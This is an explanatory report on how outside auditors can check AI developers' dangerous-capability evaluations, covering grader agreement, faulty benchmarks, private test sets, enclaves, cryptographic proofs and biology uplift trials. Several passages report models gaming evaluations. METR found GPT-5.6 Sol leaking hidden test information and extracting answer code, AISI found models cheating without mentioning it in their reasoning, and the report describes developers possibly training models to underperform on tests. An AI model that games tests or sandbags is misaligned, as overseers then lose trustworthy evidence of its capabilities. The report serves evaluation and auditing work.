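The expert and the model agree on 180 of the 200 answers, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. The expert passes 17.5% of the answers and the model 22.5%. By chance they would both pass 0.175 × 0.225, or 3.9%, and both fail 0.825 × 0.775, or 63.9%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is about 0.679. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), or 0.69. A grader who failed all 200 answers without reading them would agree with the expert 82.5% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

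Kappa doesn't show whether one grader is more lenient. In the table, the model's grades give a score five points higher than the expert's. If the 20 disagreements had split ten each way, kappa would still be 0.69, but both graders' scores would have been 20%. An auditor therefore needs all four counts.

Reported agreement between graders varies widely. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams, reports that a model grader and a human reviewer agreed on 89.5% of 200 judgements, with a kappa of 0.69. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82. The model's most common mistake was to pass answers that people had failed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.983 between five rounds of grading by the same model. That shows the grader was consistent, but not that it was accurate, because a grader that made the same mistakes every time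 could also score this high.

Human graders don't always agree either. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers used a rubric to grade answers about software security. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.41 and 0.42 on two sets of questions, and a senior colleague settled their differences. Two equally careful outside graders might well have given a different score. Simpler rubrics help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that model graders matched people about 20 points better when they could only pass or fail each item than when they could also give partial credit.

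None of these comparisons used questions about weapons, so they can't show how closely a model grader would match a virologist on dangerous ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would have developers state at least their human graders' qualifications and affiliations. For full credit, they would also state how many graders they used and how they recruited them. If the company gave an auditor the answers and the rubric, she could measure the agreement herself by paying two experts to grade a couple of hundred answers.

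### Refusals, timeouts and cheating

Refusals, crashes and abandoned attempts all lower a plain pass rate, and someone who saw only the scores would mistake them for lack of skill. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's misuse filter in 30%. Several agents gave up early on difficult tasks.

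Token and time limits also affect scores. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives no credit to a model that runs out of tokens before answering. The model submits its answer as a program that must run within 30 seconds, so a correct but slower program fails.

Cheating causes more trouble because an evaluator first has to detect it. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried it, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The rates in AISI's hacking tests ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Many attempts fail, and CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its tests.

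Evaluators increasingly use language models to search for cheating, and these searches also make errors. CAISI had three models rate each transcript for cheating on a scale of 1 to 10 and reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. A cut-off of 7 would have produced fewer cases.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared two such searchers with human reviewers on four kinds of flaw. Weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.15 to 0.75. Of the transcripts in which people confirmed that the model had access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. On CVE-Bench, both flagged almost every run as suspicious, probably because searching for hidden information is part of hacking. If an auditor and a company use different searchers, they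 may disagree about how many runs to disqualify before they discuss what to do with those runs.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

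METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. It also calculated the result in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three figures is more than twenty times the lowest. The interval for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

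Each treatment relies on a guess about what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, though it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them is fair only if it cheated as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. An outsider with METR's transcripts could reproduce all three numbers but would have no way to choose between them. To learn what Sol would have done, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. A different prompt might also help, since METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

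METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts Sol below the lower "High" threshold in that area. The time horizon could not show whether Sol met either threshold.

### Faulty tasks

A perfect grader will still give the wrong score if the task or its answer key is wrong. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

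For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in one particular way. For example, one problem's tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the report didn't describe. For example, one report described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others.

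The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Because OpenAI looked only at frequent failures, the audit had little chance of finding tests lax enough to pass bad fixes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found problems in it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If all of these tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%,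 yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests are too lax or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. In a dangerous capability test, errors that lower every score would make every model look safer than it is.

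An outsider could have found many of the SWE-bench faults without OpenAI's help, because the bug reports, tests and reference fixes are public, as they are for the public part of SWE-bench Pro. She could have found the `get_annotation` problem by reading the bug report alongside the tests. Transcripts would have helped her find where to look, but she could have produced her own by running any model. Without the tests or the reference fixes, she would have had little chance of finding the problem, since the bug report contains no clue to the missing name.

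An outside auditor could not have found most of the FrontierMath errors, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 remaining problems. With transcripts, she might have grown suspicious if several strong models had reached the same "wrong" answer by sound reasoning, but she would have needed the answer key to confirm the error. She would also have needed transcripts to notice Sol's cheating or HAL's missing grades. Dangerous capability tests are usually private too, so their errors, like FrontierMath's, are harder for outsiders to find than SWE-bench's.

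### What recomputing requires

To recompute a score, an auditor needs the complete transcripts, including everything the model submitted, and the answer key or rubric. She also needs the exact version of the grading program or, for a model grader, the model's version and its instructions. She needs the rules for restarting runs, excluding them and handling cheating. If anything is missing, she may have to rerun the evaluation. *Benchmark Factory* could not re-score some results because nobody had stored the code the models wrote, so the researchers had to run the models again.

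With the right records, an auditor can recompute results quickly and find many errors. Liu checked two public leaderboards in a few days without running a model. In more than half of the HAL runs with logs, the software had counted some model calls twice and reported double the real cost. In 68% of 2,334 records from the flight reservation test, the list of the model's actions also included actions by the grading program. An auditor reading those records would have credited the model with steps it never took, and in 58 of them the model had taken no action.

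Liu also found that a newer grader can change old scores. On τ²-bench, another customer service test, a new version changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks, which reversed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. On a telephone company test, the newer grader did not recognise the format of four old files, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. An auditor should therefore use the company's version of the grader before trying a newer one.

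She may not need to read every transcript. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reading about 75 is enough to rule out a flaw that affects more than 5% of runs, if she finds no case of it and would spot 80% of the cases she read. The chance of missing such a flaw in 75 transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵, or a little under 5%. In the ransomware test, however, a flaw in 5% of the runs could move the score by five points. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and advises evaluators to describe how they reviewed transcripts when they report results.

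An auditor may not be able to see a fault in the scoring program from the transcripts alone, so she also needs the program. She can't detect weak elicitation by recomputing the score either, because she will get the same low score however little the company tried.

The auditor also can't check runs that the company never gave her. Suppose the company had first tried a better scaffold, scored 45%, deleted those logs and then run the 400 attempts that produced 24%. The transcripts she received would all be genuine and correctly graded. To detect the missing runs, she would need a record that the company couldn't quietly edit, such as a test plan filed with her beforehand or the computing provider's usage logs, which would show far more tokens than 400 runs could have used.

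## Test sets that developers and evaluators keep private

Most of the checks described so far require the auditor to see the tasks. In dangerous capability testing, the people who wrote the tasks often keep them secret, because some would be dangerous to publish and others would stop working as tests once a model had trained on them.

### Hazardous questions and leaked questions

A test question about making a biological weapon needs a correct answer, and a file of several hundred such answers could help someone make a weapon. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as one reason evaluators keep their test sets private. Evaluators also want to avoid what researchers call contamination. Developers train models on large parts of the internet, so a published test tends to end up in the training data, and a model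 that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill.

Models are often contaminated with leaked test data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

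An inflated score on a dangerous capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a company that knows the questions could also train its model to do badly on them, which would make it look safer than it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to hide evaluations from developers. A company could also lower the score unintentionally by using the questions as examples of what the model should refuse to answer.

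Private test sets limit outside checkers in different ways depending on whether the concern is hazard or contamination. If the questions are hazardous, only a few vetted people can ever read them, and a leak does lasting harm. Those people can still use the whole test, and it doesn't matter much if the developer has seen it. If the concern is contamination, the evaluator can publish old questions once she has replaced them, but she must hide the current ones from the developer. This is difficult because the developer's computers run the model, so testing it through the company's online interface sends the company every question in plain text. The team behind ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark in the ARC series, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set. They accept some risk that those puzzles will leak, and they keep another set away from commercial models entirely.

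Both kinds of secrecy also make faulty questions harder for outsiders to find.

### Who holds the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) belongs to SecureBio, which doesn't build the models it tests. The test covers how to fix practical problems in virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a language model's results on the VCT, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack.

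Because SecureBio holds the questions, it can test any company's model in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how this exposed a problem in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI had used an early version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. An assessment comparing only those scores would have found no increase in risk. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended format, in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think the first format may have been too easy to show the difference.

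Without the questions, an outsider could only have noticed that the two scores were the same, and she still has to take SecureBio's word for the new ones. The test is not fully secret from developers either, since companies whose models have been tested have had the questions on their servers.

Developers' in-house sets give an outsider much less. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included 33 private "Bioweapons knowledge questions" supplied by the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic said that they covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan, or whether a vague summary would count as a correct answer. With only 33 questions, the standard error is almost nine percentage points if a model gets half of them right.

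OpenAI also has a private set of long-form questions on biological risk, which it developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific. Outsiders can't test a rival's model on either company's questions, so readers can't compare Anthropic's score with OpenAI's, which comes from different questions.

One advantage of an in-house set is that a company that never intends to share its questions can ask directly about the dangerous steps. SecureBio avoids such questions. The tests most widely available to outsiders are therefore further from the threat that the thresholds describe.

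### FrontierMath and its held-back problems

The organisation that runs a test may not be the only one that holds it. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for it. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until OpenAI announced o3's record score in December 2024. Epoch AI then disclosed it in a footnote to its paper. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, they had not known of OpenAI's role, and most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

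OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI held back a separate set so that it could test models independently. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back set, which it was still developing. Epoch AI later measured a much lower score for the released o3, but this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the gap has other plausible explanations.

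An evaluator can detect contamination by holding back some of the test questions. Suppose she writes 300 biology questions, keeps 50 chosen at random, and gives the company the other 250. Because she chose at random, the two sets should be about equally hard. A model that has learned the answers to the shared questions will score higher on them than on the 50 it has never seen, and one that the company has trained to fail the shared questions will score lower on them.

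With only 50 questions held back, the comparison is imprecise. If the model gets 60% on the shared questions and 44% on the held-back ones, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 points, so the 16-point gap is barely significant. Holding back 150 questions would make it possible to detect gaps of about 11 points, but the company would have fewer questions for its own tests.

She can also detect only exposure to these questions. A company that trained its model on thousands of similar questions would raise both scores, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is cheating or legitimate training. Finally, she can fully rely on the held-back questions only once with each company, because the company could keep them after she runs them on its servers.

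### Describing a test without releasing it

An outsider who can't get the questions can still ask for a good description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for such a description, covering the threat, the test's design and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline used for comparison, and the developer's interpretation. A report should include the number of questions, an example question, the exact model tested, the safeguards active during the test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

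If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer gives that detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes the third party's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, which is usually easier than trusting the developer alone.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. STREAM also acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate results, because the model version, the scaffold or the questions may be private. In practice, the standard helps outsiders review a test's method.

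Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped to write the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The number of criteria each report met at least partly depended on the test:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
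|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, which OpenAI adapted from a published benchmark | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies had met the minimum, so each could improve a lot by copying the others. No company met the minimum for the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies withhold examples because they fear hazards or contamination. They argue that one example leaks very little, and that a developer can black out the most sensitive part, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in 2024.

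Outsiders can sometimes add a comparison that the developer left out. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder format of VCT. Outsiders could not have made it for an in-house test with no published baseline.

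These results are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. They had also picked companies already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or one with too little detail to score.

### What the evaluator needs to hide

STREAM helps a developer to keep hazardous details from the public. It doesn't help an evaluator to keep her questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues describe a conflict that runs in both directions. Let *P*_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Let *P*_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*_M what the owner needs to know from her. They call it a mutual privacy problem when both

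*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

The auditor may need the model's internals, its exact version or details of its training, all of which the company guards. The company wants to be sure that she stays within the agreed limits and protects what she receives. The obvious way to check is to monitor her work, but whoever does so will see her test questions.

An outside auditor may need to hide her method as well as her test questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this problem to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test because signs such as the steering wheel's position and the engine's running time closely followed the published procedure, and it then changed how the car behaved. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an outsider is testing its model and controls the model throughout.

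The company also has reasonable fears about letting evaluators in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks of such access, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. It rates these risks for six kinds of access, from sending ordinary queries to seeing the model's internals.

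Companies currently settle the conflict mostly in their own favour. Evaluators use an interface that the company runs, and they cannot verify a promise not to keep their questions. They also cannot verify compliance with the EU's Code of Practice, which bars signatories from storing evaluators' inputs without permission. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline.

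A good argument against hiding the evaluator's methods is that the developer usually knows best how to get the most out of its model. After the group now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give the evaluator more information about the model without seeing the test, and that the evaluator's independence is worth the time spent rediscovering what the developer already knows. But an evaluator with less than a week of access may not have that time.

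A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and report only the result. The company would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. The methods below are attempts to do the same with cryptography or special hardware.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. To commit to a file, its owner publishes the hash. Later she shows the file to someone she trusts, who computes the hash again, and a match proves that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published.

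The ransomware company could publish hashes of its forty practice networks, its grading program and its test plan before it ran the model. An auditor given the files a year later could check them against the hashes to confirm that the company hadn't swapped a hard network for an easy one. She could also publish hashes of her own questions before the company finished training. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer could publish the hash of a private benchmark and use the benchmark to compare two models without releasing the questions.

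Computing a hash takes almost no computation. But a company could publish hashes of five test plans and later reveal only the plan that gave the best result, so the auditor has to insist on a single commitment for each evaluation. A hash also doesn't show that anyone ran the test, let alone that the model scored 24%.

A fast extension checks part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values the model computes while answering, then reveals only the values along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. The auditor confirms that those values follow from each other. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. However, a false computation elsewhere in the network could go undetected, and every check reveals a few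 of the secret weights to the auditor.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps everything inside it encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign statements about the software running in the enclave. Such a signed statement is an attestation. With an enclave, the company and the auditor can test a secret model on secret questions:

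1. They agree on the software that will run, and one of them starts the enclave.
2. The enclave produces an attestation containing a hash of that software.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The company encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts her questions, so that only this enclave can read them. They both upload.
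5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version that also binds the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes all of this in a public log. They ran three ordinary safety and knowledge benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 questions each. Their enclave had no graphics chip, which made it slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip, which is the usual way to run a model. An ordinary processor without an enclave cost $2.61. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, a hacking attempt in which the model wrote a million tokens would take about six days.

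The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues stored its weights at lower precision. The compressed model got 51.4% right on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The researchers' system can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, and they suggest that a company could audit the compressed model and sell the full one. This is a bad idea for a rule-out claim, because the compressed model could score below a threshold that the full model would cross.

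Trask and colleagues used an enclave that includes a graphics chip to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model with secret weights. They used unpublished prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also tested the model on its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of under 5% for the extra computing overhead, which comes from the chip's manufacturer, NVIDIA. Agreeing on contracts and reviewing each other's code took far more effort. The work is a considerable advance on a 2024 trial with the UK's institute and Anthropic, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

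Both sides may also have secret code. Trask and colleagues propose that each may black out parts of its program, as long as special software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. This didn't fully work in the Google test. The team decided that rewriting Gemini's software without its proprietary parts would take too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or screen all of the code, but it accepted the arrangement.

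An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to check its hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. Schnabl and colleagues note that running the same audit on hardware from several makers would make the result harder to fake, but would expose the secrets if any one of the systems were broken.

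The Google test measured how the model responds to harmful requests, which is simpler than measuring how well it can attack a network. The test also ran on one graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-chip tests for future work. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only a single combined result, so an auditor couldn't read the transcripts to find runs that crashed or in which the model cheated. AVERI could, because the enclave it used released the answers to it.

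### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who wants to check whether an insurance company's private model is accurate on data she has chosen. The company can prove that it is without showing her the model. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't require her to trust a chip.

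South and colleagues worked out the procedure for evaluations. The company translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and generates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. It runs the model on the test questions as usual and records the inputs and outputs. For each output, it then computes a proof that a model whose weights have a certain hash produces this output from this input. It either bundles these proofs or combines them into a single proof of the overall score that keeps the individual answers hidden. Anyone with the small key can check the result.

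The company does almost all of the computing, because it has to make the proofs. For nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, making one proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key, while checking it took 2.7 seconds. Each token a language model writes needs its own proof.

These proofs have since quickly become faster to produce. zkLLM (Sun et al., 2024) handled models with billions of parameters. *DiFR* (2025) still called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half on one graphics chip. He also describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic developed at the same time.

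| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

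The rows measure different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token for each passage, and according to Solberg it doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that someone could recover secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models. Other researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the model's layers and handled a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

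Cost is no longer a serious obstacle for a written test, but it is for a hacking test. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving one answer of that length to each of VCT's 279 questions would cost about $18 for a model of this size. At the same price per token, 400 hacking runs of 50 million tokens each would cost over $300,000, and long contexts cost more. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated proofs of this kind as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

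The proof also concerns a slightly different model, because a proof needs exact arithmetic and Solberg converts the original into a version that uses only whole numbers. The converted model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two models from a related family, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within two points of the original, but small differences would have more time to grow in long hacking runs.

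The more serious limit for secret tests is that the developer makes the proof, and so must have the questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that South and colleagues' method assumes the model's owner sees the whole audit. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from the auditor, but an evaluator who wants to hide her questions from the developer needs an enclave.

A proof also covers only the model's part of a test. In the ransomware example, it could show that the model wrote a certain command after seeing a certain reply from the practice network, but not that the reply was genuine, because the company supplies it. South and colleagues say that proving what happens when a model's code runs is much harder than proving that the model wrote it. And if the company used a poor scaffold and a limit of 200 commands, it could prove the resulting 24% even though a better setup might have produced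 a higher score.

### Are the committed weights the ones people use?

An attestation or proof about a file of weights is useful to customers only if the company uses the same file to answer them. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights and compute the hash. When the weights are secret, South and colleagues suggest that customers or auditors challenge the company at random to prove that a particular answer came from the weights with the published hash. This checks only the challenged answers, so a company that sometimes used a different model might not be caught. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the commercial service in an enclave too, so that each answer comes with an attestation that identifies the audited model.

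These solutions work when the company tests the model it sells. But the best dangerous capability tests use a helpful-only version, which has different weights, so its hash can't match even if the company is honest. The auditor needs evidence that the company made both versions from the same model and changed only the refusals. Schnabl and colleagues say that the step in which their enclave compresses a model could also cover fine-tuning. That might supply the evidence, but they haven't built it.

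## Why human trials and expert panels are hard to repeat

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can show that a certain model gave certain answers, but some of the most important dangerous capability tests measure what people can do with a model. A company can most directly test whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen by giving the model to some amateurs. An auditor repeating the test needs new people, and their results can differ from the company's for reasons unrelated to the model.

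### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers decide what kind of person fits the threat scenario, such as an adult with no laboratory experience, and recruit people who match. They randomly assign each person to a group that can use the model and the internet or to a control group that has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in talent and motivation. Everyone gets the same task and amount of time, and graders judge the results without knowing who had the model.

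Trials usually report a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, the risk ratio is 2. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this example, the odds ratio is 0.25/0.11, or 2.25. The two measures are close when success is rare but not when it is common. For success rates of 80% and 40%, the risk ratio is still 2 but the odds ratio is 6. An auditor comparing two trials has to know which measure each one used.

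*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### The largest laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest trial of its type. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes. The tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.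 The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment.

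The researchers' main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant grew the cells, assembled the DNA and produced the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and significant. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with models than without.

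So few people completed the main sequence that Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a single statistical analysis. They estimated that using a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The upper limit is the most useful result. It suggests that mid-2025 models, used the way these people used them, probably didn't multiply the success rate on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating that figure as a worst case.

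The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Trials that developers run

In most developers' trials, participants write a plan or protocol and experts grade it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison group had basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose because they are the easiest alternative to reach. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in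 Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

One unusual participant can change ratios like these substantially. If ten people in a control group average 25 points and the model group averages 63, the ratio is about 2.5. If one of the ten had scored 75 instead of 25, the control average would be 30 and the ratio would be 2.1.

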